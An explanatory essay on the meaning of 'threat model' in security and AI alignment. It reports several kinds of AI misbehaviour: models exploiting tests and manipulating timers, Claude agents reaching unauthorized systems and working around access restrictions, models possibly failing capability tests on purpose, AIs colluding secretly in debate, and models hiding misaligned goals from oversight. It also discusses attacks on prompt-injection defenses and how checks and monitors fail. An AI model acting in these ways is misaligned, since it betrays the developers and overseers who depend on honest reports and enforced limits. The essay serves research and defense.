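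A story like this can be told without an attacker, as in a post on the LessWrong page about whether a brain disease spreading among deer could infect people. Threat models in security don't have to include a story. The Dolev–Yao model, for example, leaves out why anyone would attack the network and what happens after a secret leaks.

### One theft written out both ways

Suppose an AI company worries that an employee will steal the weights of its best model. Its security team might write:

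*No single employee who can run programs on the research computers, but is not an administrator, can copy the weights out of the company within a year. The employee knows how all the defenses work. We assume that the administrators are honest and that the hardware works as designed.*

Somebody who studies catastrophic risks might write this instead:

*The company trains a model that is very good at finding software flaws. To keep up with a competitor, it lets researchers copy the weights to poorly protected test machines. An engineer with gambling debts sells a copy to a criminal gang. The gang retrains the model to ignore its restrictions and uses it to shut down hospitals in several countries.*

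| Question | Security version | Scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the attacker? | any one employee who isn't an administrator | an engineer with debts, then a gang |
| With what access? | can run programs on the research computers | can reach a copy on a test machine |
| By what steps? | any steps within those limits | copy, sell, retrain, attack |
| How likely is it? | no answer | no answer until somebody estimates each step |
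| What counts as a defense? | something that stops every such employee | anything that breaks one link in the story |

The scenario is one path through an attack tree, extended backward to explain how the thief got the chance and forward to the harm. The security version covers every path open to the employee, including those nobody has drawn. But it ends with the theft, so it gives no reason to help hospitals keep backups, which is an obvious measure to draw from the scenario.

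Neither version is a forecast as written. To turn the scenario into one, an analyst might guess a 2% chance that the engineer sells the weights, a 50% chance that the gang then gets the model working, and a 10% chance that it then causes this much damage. The whole story has a probability of 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.1%. More details can only lower that figure, even if they make the story more convincing.

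### Shah's definition and DeepMind's review

The LessWrong page credits a more detailed definition to Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind. In *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, Shah says a threat model combines a *development model*, which explains how people come to build AGI, with a *risk model*, which explains how AGI leads to existential catastrophe. "AGI" usually stands for artificial general intelligence, but Shah uses it for any powerful AI system and deliberately leaves the level of power vague.

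Shah uses two incomplete threat models to show why both parts matter. The first concerns a utility maximizer, an AI system that always picks the plan that best achieves its goal. Its risk model is that such a system would seek power and resources, which suggests remedies such as building systems that pursue their goals less relentlessly. But without a development model, nobody can tell how likely people are to build one. The second concerns language models, which are a plausible route to AGI, but it lacks a risk model, so researchers don't know what to fix.

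Shah's own threat model has both parts. In it, neural networks learn general skills from training on many different tasks. Then the world changes, for example because a pandemic starts, and a network adapts skillfully but stops doing what people want. Possible remedies include searching for situations that trigger this failure and having the network fall back on a safe policy in unfamiliar situations.

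In 2022 Shah and seven colleagues published DeepMind's *Clarifying AI X-risk*, which sorts earlier threat models by their technical cause and their path to catastrophe. One cause is *specification gaming*, in which the feedback during training rewards the wrong behavior. Another is *goal misgeneralization*, in which a system in a new situation competently pursues a goal its designers didn't intend. On the most common path, a misaligned system seeks power. On another, which may involve no attacker, many systems that people depend on interact in harmful ways and nobody can easily stop using them.

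The group also described the catastrophe it considered most likely *if* misaligned AI causes one. In this scenario, developers scale up current methods, a system learns to plan toward an unintended goal and hides that it is doing so, and important people fail to respond to the warning signs. DeepMind notes that its choice of scenario is independent of how probable a catastrophe is.

Some scenarios do come with a probability. The companion *Threat Model Literature Review* summarizes an argument by Joseph Carlsmith, who multiplies the probabilities of six claims and gets a 5% chance of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. Carlsmith would raise this by a couple of percentage points, because a catastrophe could also happen in ways that don't fit all six claims. Similarly, the 0.1% for the stolen weights covers only one specific scenario, so the chance that an employee steals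 them in any way is higher.

### A misunderstanding in 2021

In spring 2021, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano answered questions on the Alignment Forum in *AMA*. Neel Nanda, another researcher, asked why people had written so little about "concrete threat models" for existential catastrophe. Christiano replied that a threat model seemed more like "a model of the space of threats" than a short list of things to discover.

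Shah then said that Nanda was probably using the term as Shah did, dividing up the space of possible threats and calling each piece a threat model. Shah compared this to security, where people choose a set of capabilities that an attacker could have. Shah added that security people may hope to choose a threat model that contains *all* the threats they expect, in which case the analogy isn't a good one.

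Christiano answered with an example from security. A threat would be a particular team of hackers with a particular motive. The threat model would be a looser description of what such hackers might have, such as one or two unpublished software flaws and perhaps a collaborator inside the company, "but not one with admin privileges".

Shah had good reason for doubt. One type of attacker often includes another, so a defense that stops any employee with access to the research computers also stops the engineer with debts. RAND's criminal syndicate and disgruntled employee are an exception, since neither includes the other. Scenarios rarely overlap in this way. For example, a method that prevents goal misgeneralization does nothing about harmful interactions between systems that each work as intended. A security team can therefore cover many threats by choosing one demanding attacker, while people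 who work from scenarios have to keep adding new ones.

### How the two get confused

Suppose the company responds to its scenario by banning copies of the weights on test machines, then announces that it has "addressed the insider threat model". This is true of the scenario, but a customer who knows the phrase from security will conclude that an employee can't steal the weights. The same engineer could still hide code in a program that is allowed to load the weights, and send them out a little at a time. Blocking ten scenarios would mislead the customer in the same way, because nobody has shown that the ten cover everything an employee can do.

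People can also mistake assumptions about an attacker for predictions. A security team may design its defenses to withstand a dishonest chief executive because it wants the weights to be safe whether or not the chief executive is honest. The board may misread this as a claim that the chief executive is dishonest, and object. Likewise, a team that considers only employees who act alone hasn't predicted that employees won't work together.

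A similar confusion arises when people use "threat model" for both attacks and accidents. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, describe "adversarial" and "non-adversarial" threat models, using the second term for those that cover unintended harm. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, go further and suggest that in safety the "adversary" is often complexity or uncertainty. This metaphor is misleading because uncertainty doesn't search the defenses for a weak point.

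In their example, Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line and adds a checksum, a short number calculated from the message. Bob repeats the calculation to see whether the message arrived intact. With a 32-bit checksum, a randomly garbled message passes about once in four billion times. An attacker who alters the message can calculate a new checksum, so the altered message always passes. To stop the attacker, Alice and Bob need a check that depends on a secret key.

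A security claim covers every attacker in class C, while a claim about accidents averages over the errors that happen to occur. Qi and colleagues apply this distinction to language models. Training a model to refuse harmful requests reduces accidental harm, but people who try can easily get around it. This weakness doesn't prove that the training is worthless, though some critics say it does. A low rate of accidents also isn't evidence that a model resists attack.

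### Safety frameworks and the EU code

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, uses both ideas but calls only one of them a "threat model". It explains threat models as "the specific ways that models might pose threats" and elsewhere equates them with catastrophic risks. This is close to the scenario meaning.

The same policy also describes several attackers in the way a security team would:

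- people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, who want to make known chemical or biological weapons
- a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programs, which wants to develop new ones
- insiders "with maximal levels of access", up to and including the chief executive

The third attacker is an insider. For AI that can automate research, Anthropic recommends that developers argue convincingly that such an insider couldn't use the AI to cause a catastrophe. This adversary model is far more demanding than the one in the example above, where the employee isn't an administrator. But the recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it can't commit to following it regardless of what competitors do.

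The recommendations also contain a trust assumption. Security should be at roughly SL4, RAND's second-highest level, but companies or states under a credible shared safety regime needn't treat each other as threats to their weights. If one of them cheats, the recommended security may be too weak.

Anthropic acknowledges that its list is limited. Its first Risk Report under the new policy focuses on "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks". A reader who understood "threat model" in the security sense might still expect the report to cover everything a given class of attackers could do.

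The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) calls the stories "systemic risk scenarios", which is a clearer name. Companies can follow the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign it identify the large-scale risks from a model and develop scenarios for each one. They then gather evidence, test the model and estimate the risk before deciding whether it is acceptable. Keeping the estimate separate from the story makes it harder to mistake a scenario for a forecast. It is less certain that the scenarios will cover enough, because the code requires only an "appropriate" number of them, at an appropriate level of detail.

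### Why researchers want scenarios

A security team can list what an employee has access to because the employee and the computers already exist. Researchers who worry about future AI systems often can't make such a list, but a scenario gives them somewhere to start. In the 2021 exchange, Nanda had the impression that a researcher's plans often come from an underlying threat model, and that different threat models lead to different research.

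DeepMind's *Threat Model Literature Review* judges scenarios by this standard. It criticizes Carlsmith's argument for lacking a development model, because it is hard to come up with concrete research questions without one. When the DeepMind group sorted the scenarios, it found none in which goal misgeneralization leads to catastrophe through the interaction of many systems, and it suggested that somebody write one.

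Christiano suggested that people write so few detailed scenarios partly because anything concrete is almost certainly wrong, and critics may use the mistakes to dismiss the author's broader view. The work is also slow, and it isn't clear what to do with the result. These are reasonable complaints about scenarios as predictions, but a scenario with wrong details can still suggest a useful experiment. For example, researchers can test how a system behaves when its surroundings change, whether or not Shah's pandemic ever happens.

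The looser meaning is therefore worth keeping, preferably under the EU's name for it. Once a system exists and people know what it can access, they can use the scenario to help write an adversary model. In the stolen weights scenario, they would ask what else the engineer could have done with the same access.

### Ngo's proposal to drop misuse and misalignment

People who list AI threat scenarios usually separate *misuse*, in which humans use AI to do harm, from *misalignment*, in which an AI system decides to do harm itself. Richard Ngo's talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, based on research he did at OpenAI, proposes dropping the distinction. He argues that as AI systems become agents, misusing one will mostly mean telling it to do something harmful on its own, and that after that first instruction the two cases look much the same.

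Ngo argues that they also require similar technical work. A company that monitors its users for misuse needs many of the same tools to monitor its AI systems. Looking for a backdoor, a hidden trigger planted in a model, resembles looking for the conditions under which a deceptive model would change its behavior. A person who writes a jailbreak and an AI system that sends a hidden message to another AI system are both looking for an input that makes a model misbehave.

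For governments, Ngo thinks it matters more who the actors are. If terrorists are the main danger in biological weapons, that is a reason not to release powerful models openly. If states are the main danger, open release may be better, because states will have such models anyway and release could help defenders. The problem of misaligned AI varies just as much between a system on a lone server in the Bahamas and one that a major military uses everywhere.

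Ngo would group these cases under the term *misaligned coalition*, a group of humans and AI systems that tries to grab power illegitimately. Defenders usually wouldn't need to know which members are in charge.

This seems right for detection and containment. If model weights are leaving the company through the engineer's account, the security team should cut the connection whether the engineer or an AI agent is responsible. Who is responsible matters more afterward. The company can fire the engineer, but if an AI agent did it unprompted, every other copy of the model may be inclined to do the same.

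The definition also leaves out harm that nobody intends, such as harm from the interacting systems DeepMind describes. It specifies the coalition's goal but doesn't limit its knowledge or resources. *Reframing AGI Threat Models* distinguishes small coalitions from large ones but doesn't classify them clearly beyond that. To test a defense against a misaligned coalition, somebody would still have to specify what its members know and can access.

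## Who the adversary is in an alignment argument

People who compare AI alignment to computer security disagree about whether alignment has an attacker at all, partly because they have different candidates in mind. The attacker could be an outside person who manipulates a model's inputs, the training process that produces the model, or the trained model itself. They differ in the properties that make an attacker hard to stop:

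| Candidate | Does it have goals? | Does it adapt? | Does it respond to the defense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside person | yes | yes | yes, after studying it |
| Training process | no, only a score that developers chose | it changes the model to raise the score | only if the defense affects the score |
| Trained model | disputed | during a task and through further training | only if it can detect the defense and has a reason to defeat it |

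### People who manipulate inputs

Researchers have for years written adversary models in which the attacker is an outside person. Much of this work concerns *adversarial examples*, inputs designed to make a model err. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini shows a photo of a cat with changes too small for people to notice. A model that recognized the original photo classifies the altered one as guacamole with 99% confidence.

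Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, ask anyone who proposes a defense for an adversary model with the usual three parts:

- goals: whether any mistake counts as success or only a particular one, such as labeling a malicious program harmless
- knowledge: *white-box* attackers know the whole model, including its weights, while *black-box* attackers can only send it inputs and see some of what comes back
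- capabilities: how much the attacker may change the input

For images, the last item is usually a limit on the distance between the original x and the altered version x′, written D(x, x′) ≤ ε. Under one common measure, no pixel may change by more than ε. (Here ε limits the change, not the attacker's chance of success.) Class C then contains every attacker who stays within the limit, and a model's score is the share of images it still gets right after the worst allowed change.

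Researchers usually can't compute the worst allowed change exactly, so they estimate it by attacking the model. The attack should be *adaptive*, which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines as constructed after the defense is fully specified, using knowledge of it. This follows Kerckhoffs' principle, under which a defender assumes that the attacker knows how the system works.

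One of Carlini's demonstrations shows why the attack has to fit the defense. Attacks on image models typically follow the *gradient*, which indicates how to change each pixel to increase the model's error. A defense can scramble the gradient without making the model any harder to fool. Carlini tested a defense from a leading security conference. The defended model was right on 92% of ordinary images, but its accuracy on a sample rose to 100% under the developers' own attack, which should have lowered it. Carlini changed one character in the code to make the attack follow the gradient in the opposite direction, and accuracy fell to 5%.

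Defenses often fail against adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the defense. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, defeated thirteen published defenses whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks of their own. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, defeated twelve defenses for language models. The original evaluations of most of these twelve found that almost no attacks succeeded, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The 2025 paper deliberately assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, so its results show that these defenses can be broken, but not how often an ordinary attacker would break them.

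The gap in success rate between fixed and adaptive attacks varies. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the highest success rate on one small model, averaged across defenses, rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. Defenses outside the model, such as limits on an agent's actions, could do better. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that no result yet shows them failing in the same way, though nobody has tested them as thoroughly.

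The attacker's access, C in the general form of a security claim, is as easy to specify for a language model as for an image classifier. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), for example, allows the attacker up to ten rounds of queries to the defended agent and excludes pixel-level changes and compromised browsers. It's harder to specify what counts as winning the game G. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, point out that people disagree about which answers are harmful, and that some answers fall between a refusal and real help.

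### A precise model of an unlikely attacker

A clear adversary model can still describe an attacker who doesn't exist. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would need their altered inputs to be indistinguishable from the originals, and found no compelling example. One popular example was an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign to fool self-driving cars, but that attacker could knock the sign over instead, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time.

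Real attackers have different limits. People who illegally stream a boxing match must evade software that recognizes copyrighted video, but their viewers don't mind if the picture is cropped or has a strange border. Spammers write their messages from scratch, so there is no original to stay close to. The usual distance measures also poorly reflect what people see, since shifting a whole image by one pixel is barely visible but counts as a large change.

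Carlini and colleagues concede that small pixel changes match real threats poorly. They defend this threat model as an exercise, because a system that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against attackers with more freedom. That's a good reason to distrust a system that fails the test, but passing is little evidence that a system can withstand an attacker who can, for example, knock over a road sign.

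Eight years later, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) gave a better example in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, which considers AI systems that people trust to check images for them. They showed several leading models a $50 watch and a $440 one, and all the models recommended the expensive watch. When they altered the photo of the cheap watch so that publicly available image models would process it like a Rolex, they all recommended the cheap one instead. The subtlety of the change matters here because a shopper who sees an ordinary photo has no reason to doubt the advice.

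Gilmer and colleagues' objection was right when they made it, and it still holds in some areas. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites a finding that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade network intrusion detectors. Zhang and colleagues report their own experiments rather than attacks by criminals, and attentive users could notice some of the changes they made. But their work shows that an unrealistic adversary model can become realistic when people start using a system differently.

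### Whether training is an adversary

Outside attackers try to break models that already exist. A separate dispute is about whether developers face something like an attacker while they are still shaping a model's values. Pope (2023), in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, argues that they don't:

1. Security is hard because attackers adapt. A defense that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none.
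2. Training doesn't adapt in this way. If a technique produces an AI with good values 99% of the time, *gradient descent*, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights to improve its score, won't change its own tendencies to make the technique fail.
3. Users do attack AI systems, but they attack finished models, and the models don't help them by steering ordinary conversations toward inputs that would break their own rules.

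In Pope's words, the laws that govern training are not "thinking back", so they aren't adversaries.

The usual reply rejects the first premise. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gave an early version in a fictional dialogue, MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017). Like the checksum example, it contrasts accidents with attacks. Suppose 10¹⁰⁰ of the roughly 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible one-kilobyte inputs make a program misbehave. Random inputs would almost never hit one, but an attacker who understands the program might find one by searching. The security expert in the dialogue concludes that what matters "isn't so much the 'adversary' part as the optimization part".

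Training is also a search, in this case for whatever scores well. If the highest scores come from behavior the developers didn't want, strong selection can find that behavior even if no one intends it. *Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* gives an example from biology. When Michael Wade repeatedly selected groups of insects for having few adults, some of the groups came to eat more of their eggs and larvae instead of reproducing less.

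*Goodhart's law* is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once they optimize for the measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four ways this can happen, only one of which involves an adversary. In the simplest, a coach who picks basketball players purely by height gets tall players but not the best ones.

### A model that exploits its reward

To check both positions with a simplified example, suppose developers reward a coding model whenever its program passes some tests. Honest attempts pass 20% of the time. A shortcut, such as copying the expected answers into the program, always passes, but the model uses one in only 0.1% of its attempts. Each round of training reinforces each kind of attempt in proportion to its pass rate.

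The developers can add a checker that rejects 99% of shortcuts. The 1% it misses could be random, or it could be one particular kind of shortcut that the checker never recognizes. Here is the share of attempts that are shortcuts:

| Rounds of training | No checker | Checker with random misses | Checker with a blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 76% | almost 0 | 3% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | almost 0 | 99% |

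If the checker misses shortcuts at random, a shortcut passes only 1% of the time, so honest attempts outcompete shortcuts and the checker keeps working, as Pope's second premise says. If the checker instead has a blind spot, only the kind of shortcut it can't recognize survives, and it goes from catching 99% of shortcuts to catching none. Pope attributes this collapse to clever attackers, but here it happens without one.

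Training can act like an adaptive attacker when the defense affects the score and makes systematic mistakes. If developers inspect the model with a second test that never affects training, gradient descent can't select for passing it. Developers can still make that test unreliable by retraining until a model passes.

The example doesn't refute Pope's second premise as stated, because the 99% refers to whole training runs, and a technique that really succeeds in 99% of runs won't get worse with use. But developers have to estimate that figure using checks that may miss some failures. Pope suggests catching the remaining failures by training several models and having them check each other. This helps only if the models fail in different ways, and in Knight and Leveson's experiment, programmers working independently often made the same mistakes.

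Real models exploit their rewards. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes reports from METR, which evaluates AI systems, of models exploiting visible tests, using cached answers and manipulating the timer that measured their speed. It also cites *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in its tasks 0.6% of the time and R1-Zero, a version of the same model with additional reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), did so 13.9% of the time.

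This is what the selection argument predicts, though one pair of models is only suggestive evidence, as *EvalSafetyGap* cautions. The numbers don't show whether R1-Zero had any goal beyond the task. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses the term *adversarial Goodhart* only for cases where the model actively manipulates the measure. It describes the models in its experiments as too weak to do this, but says later ones might be capable of it.

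### Whether the trained model becomes an adversary

Pope grants that a misaligned AI would be an adversary but disputes how likely developers are to create one. Pope doubts that training a system to achieve a score makes it want the score, and offers the analogy of water, which runs downhill but doesn't look for creative ways to get lower, such as digging out lakebeds. Pope also rejects the argument that gradient descent is likely to create a hidden optimizer that manipulates its own training.

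Yudkowsky also wants to avoid building a hostile intelligence, but thinks this is much harder. The advice in the dialogue is never to run a search that would hurt you if it found something, even if you hope your defenses leave it nothing to find. According to Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, designing a very capable AI that doesn't become adversarial involves a strain similar to that of designing a cipher against an intelligent opponent.

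*Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* tries to show that the security comparison applies even before a hostile AI exists:

1. Developers rely on assumptions about the data, the learning process and what the system will learn from them.
2. They want to train a system that learns better than people do.
3. If one of their assumptions is false, a better learner is more likely to discover this, or to learn something that follows from it.
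4. In that case, the developers would be safer with a weaker learner.
5. They are therefore in a kind of contest with the system. They want it to act as if the assumption were true, while training rewards it for acting on the truth.

In the post's example, developers reward an AI programmer for good code and penalize it for security flaws. The AI then writes a program with a flaw they can't detect. They give it the highest reward, and so unknowingly encourage flaws of this kind.

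The third step is plausible for assumptions like "nobody can get around this checker", and it explains why a method that works on today's models might fail on stronger ones. A commenter on the post objects that the step doesn't apply to every assumption. A nuclear reactor built on a false assumption is dangerous even though it learns nothing, and an intelligent system could notice a false assumption without acting on it. The post's author replies that the assumptions that matter are about the learner itself, such as the assumption that a system trained only to predict text won't learn to make long-term plans.

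The last step is weaker because the AI programmer can avoid the penalty either by writing code with no flaws or by writing flaws that reviewers miss. Training favors the second option only if it scores better or is easier to learn. Even then, the hidden flaws are dangerous but don't mean that the AI plans to use them. The argument gives developers a reason to examine their assumptions, but it doesn't identify an attacker's goals or access.

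### An attacker shaped to win

*Extreme Security* argues that people who write about alignment often leave the details of the adversary open and then fill them in to suit the argument. For example, when somebody proposes a tool that shows what an AI is optimizing, a critic asks what happens if the AI has modified itself to pass the inspection. When somebody else proposes that two AIs debate each other, the critic asks what happens if they secretly cooperate. The post objects that these critics assume "the mind shaped exactly the way it needs to be to kill us".

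The post compares this to choosing a password. "Password" is a bad choice because attackers are likely to try it. Defenders can therefore reason about the opponents they will probably face, and AI developers have some influence over which kind of AI they face. According to the post, someone who argues that an oversight method *will* fail, not just that it is risky, should give evidence that training would produce the AI that defeats it.

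A critic who chooses the worst attacker after seeing the defense isn't necessarily cheating, since cryptographers do the same. But cryptographers fix the class C of attackers first, which the critic often doesn't do. Adding abilities to the attacker later is the reverse of the trick Gutmann mocked, in which defenders shrink their threat model after a break-in. A critic who may add any ability can defeat every proposal, which does little to show which proposals are better.

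The post concedes that its reasoning is fragile because it depends on guesses about when and how people will build very powerful AI. A wrong guess could be disastrous for the world, so a critic's question about secret cooperation may be worth testing even if the scenario is unlikely, as long as nobody treats the question as proof that the proposal fails.

A commenter offers a better defense of the critic that doesn't require an evil designer. Developers discard models that fail their safety checks, so they keep a mixture of aligned models and misaligned ones that pass. Suppose every aligned model passes, along with 1% of the others. If half of the models that training produces are aligned, 99% of those that pass are aligned. If only one in 10,000 is aligned, about 1% of those that pass are. In the second case, a developer who keeps training until something passes will almost certainly end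 up with a misaligned model that passes the checks, as the critic feared.

The commenter thinks aligned models are very rare, whereas Pope expects ordinary training methods to produce them fairly reliably. If developers knew that their checks pass 1% of misaligned models, they could settle the question by counting how many models pass. About half would pass if Pope is right, and only about one in a hundred if the commenter is right. But developers train few frontier models, and the error rate of the checks is also in dispute, because it depends on whether a misaligned model would recognize the checks and try to pass them.

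## Specifying a misaligned AI as an adversary

Developers can plan for a misaligned AI without settling how likely one is, but they have to say what it can do. Alignment proposals often leave that open, so one reader pictures a somewhat better version of today's models while another pictures a superintelligence with practically unlimited computing power. A defense that works against the first may be useless against the second.

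### A claim about a coding agent

The earlier example of a stolen model involved an employee who can run programs on an AI company's research computers. Suppose the company gives the same job to a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software on its own. We want to make precise the claim that *the coding agent cannot copy the model's weights out of the company within a year*.

The company grants the agent's access, so it can list the files the agent may change, the machines it may use and the networks it may reach, but this list can be wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet.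 Anthropic's scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the incidents but missed the fourth. A later search of 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

Agents also get past existing restrictions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes cases where Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. The adversary model should therefore cover everything the agent can reach in practice, which may be more than its permissions allow.

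The number of attempts is also a resource. Suppose the agent handles 10,000 tasks a day and has a one-in-a-million chance of exfiltrating the weights during each task. Over a year, it has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once.

The agent's knowledge is harder to list, because the company knows which documents it used in training and which files the agent has opened, but not everything the model has worked out from them. Following Kerckhoffs' principle, the company can assume that the agent knows how all the defenses work. This is the cautious assumption for a deliberate attacker, but an agent that means no harm can be more dangerous when it knows less. In the four incidents, Claude had been misinformed about where it was, though Anthropic also blames "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*,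 2026).

Nobody can list the agent's goals. An analyst can cover all of them by checking whether the agent could exfiltrate the weights, whatever its reason. This requires no theory of what the agent wants, but any agent skilled enough to be useful may be able to exfiltrate them. The analyst can instead assume something about the agent's goals, such as that it doesn't consistently pursue harmful ones. That is a trust assumption, like assuming that the administrators are honest, and it needs evidence.

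Here is an attempt that covers all goals:

*No agent running on this version of the model can copy the weights out of the company within a year, whatever it is trying to do. It can use the listed machines and knows how the defenses work. We assume that the permissions work as designed, and that the agent is no better at breaking into computers than our tests indicate.*

The claim no longer depends on the agent's goals, but it now depends heavily on the tests.

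### The agent as an insider

In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Microsoft's chief executive, Nadella (2026), similarly advises companies to treat models as insider risks, "not because they are necessarily malicious" but because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or be compromised. Companies have decades of practice limiting what employees can access and recording what they do. Nadella wants the limits on a model to be outside it, where it can't change them.

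The advice is practical because, like the Byzantine fault model, it applies whether the agent is confused, hijacked or hostile.

The comparison with employees is weaker on skill. RAND's insider has access but little expertise, while a coding agent may combine an employee's access with a professional hacker's skills. Permissions also can't prevent harm the agent does through its assigned work. A company that asks an agent whether a safety experiment succeeded has to let it answer, and a false answer doesn't violate any permission. To rule out a false answer, developers need to know more about the agent than what it can access.

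### Assuming the worst

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded, deals with this by assuming as little as possible about the AI. Its researchers treat the search for a training method as a game. A *builder* proposes a method, and a *breaker* describes a badly behaved AI that the method might produce. The builder then revises the proposal, and the breaker tries again.

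In the main example from ARC's 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge, an AI guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. A thief could steal the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI might know this had happened, so the builder trains a *reporter*, an added component that answers questions about what the AI knows. The builder trains it on cases where people know the right answer.

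The breaker replies that the reporter might learn to predict what people would believe after seeing the camera footage. During training, this gives the same answers as honest reporting, so adding more examples of the same kind wouldn't show which one the reporter had learned. If the diamond were gone and a picture of it had been placed in front of the camera, an honest reporter would say that the diamond was gone, while one that predicts people's beliefs would say that it was safe.

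This game needs no working AI, so it can expose a bad idea before anyone pays to train an AI. In the general form of a security claim, C contains every AI the method might plausibly produce, so a proposal that survived the game would be very strong, but ARC's report ended without one.

The best objection to the game also applies to critics who give the attacker new abilities after seeing the defense. The same counterexample can defeat a method that would work almost every time and one that would almost always fail, and a developer who rejects both may reject the method that would have worked on the next model. The game is more useful for finding hidden assumptions than for choosing between methods. For example, after losing to the reporter that predicts people's beliefs, the builder knows to test for such a reporter.

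### Measuring what the agent can do

Developers can also limit C by testing the agent's abilities. The results go into a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. In an *inability argument*, the developer argues that the agent couldn't do the harm even if it tried.

If the agent fails all of 300 attempts at a simulated theft, we can be 95% confident that its success rate is below about 1%. But an agent with a 1% success rate would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 real attempts. The bound also assumes that the agent tried its best. If it recognized the tests and failed on purpose, the 300 failures are little evidence of what it can do.

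Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, published in February 2026, combines tests of ability with evidence about goals. It covers the model Claude Opus 4.6 and argues that the model very probably has no consistent dangerous goals:

- Anthropic's usual training is relatively unlikely to produce such goals.
- Its alignment assessment, which included simulated scenarios and a look at the model's internals, found none.
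- The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from that assessment.

Anthropic adds that the model's limited planning ability would make ambitious harmful actions very difficult. It concludes that the risk of the model's own actions contributing to a catastrophe is "very low but not negligible".

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agrees with that conclusion but criticizes the evidence. METR was uncertain whether the model could hide its goals, partly because models can recognize that test scenarios are artificial. METR also found very limited evidence for an upper bound on what the model could do by itself. This evidence came mainly from a small survey of Anthropic's employees, and there were few falsifiable predictions about long tasks. METR was more confident in the conclusion because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a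 major incident.

Later reports describe the relevant skills more precisely. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, has separate sections on opaque reasoning, secret keeping, and careful and decisive action. In August, Anthropic's case rested mainly on the claim that its models lack strong "covert capabilities", the ability to intentionally undermine oversight. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* points out that many of the other claims depend on this one. If a model could hide misalignment well, finding no sign of it would be weak evidence that the model is aligned.

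The tests are also becoming too easy to show what a model cannot do. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic's admission that its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". An inability argument needs an upper limit on a model's ability, and passing every task establishes only a lower limit. After seeing extensive private data, METR agreed in its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

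*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects more broadly that alignment researchers have mostly used safety cases to justify a finished system at release, whereas established safety-critical industries use them throughout a system's life to reduce hazards. This is a serious problem for inability arguments, since an argument that is sound for one model may be false for its successor. They work best when the harmful task is far beyond the model's abilities, and they get weaker as those abilities improve.

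### Limiting computation

Cryptographers assume a limit on the attacker's computing power instead of testing the attacker's skills one by one. *Debate* is an attempt at something similar for alignment. Two AI systems argue about the answer to a question, a human judge picks the winner, and training rewards the winning system. Researchers hope this makes honesty the best strategy, because an equally able opponent can expose a lie.

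In theory, perfect debaters with unlimited computing power could lead a judge with very limited power to the right answer on an enormous range of questions. Real debaters can't search through every argument, so a dishonest one could make an *obfuscated argument*, with a flaw that neither side can find in a reasonable time.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) relies on a newer debate format designed to make such arguments a losing strategy. One debater, Alice, breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the other, Bob, estimates how likely each is to be true. Bob may need more computing power than Alice, but only by a polynomial factor. The adversary model therefore limits Alice's computing power relative to Bob's and does not depend on her reasons for lying.

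They apply this to an agent that does AI research in an offline data center. It might work for 12 hours, send back a paper, and then have its data center reset. Their argument has four steps:

1. Training has brought the agent close to the best strategy in the debate game.
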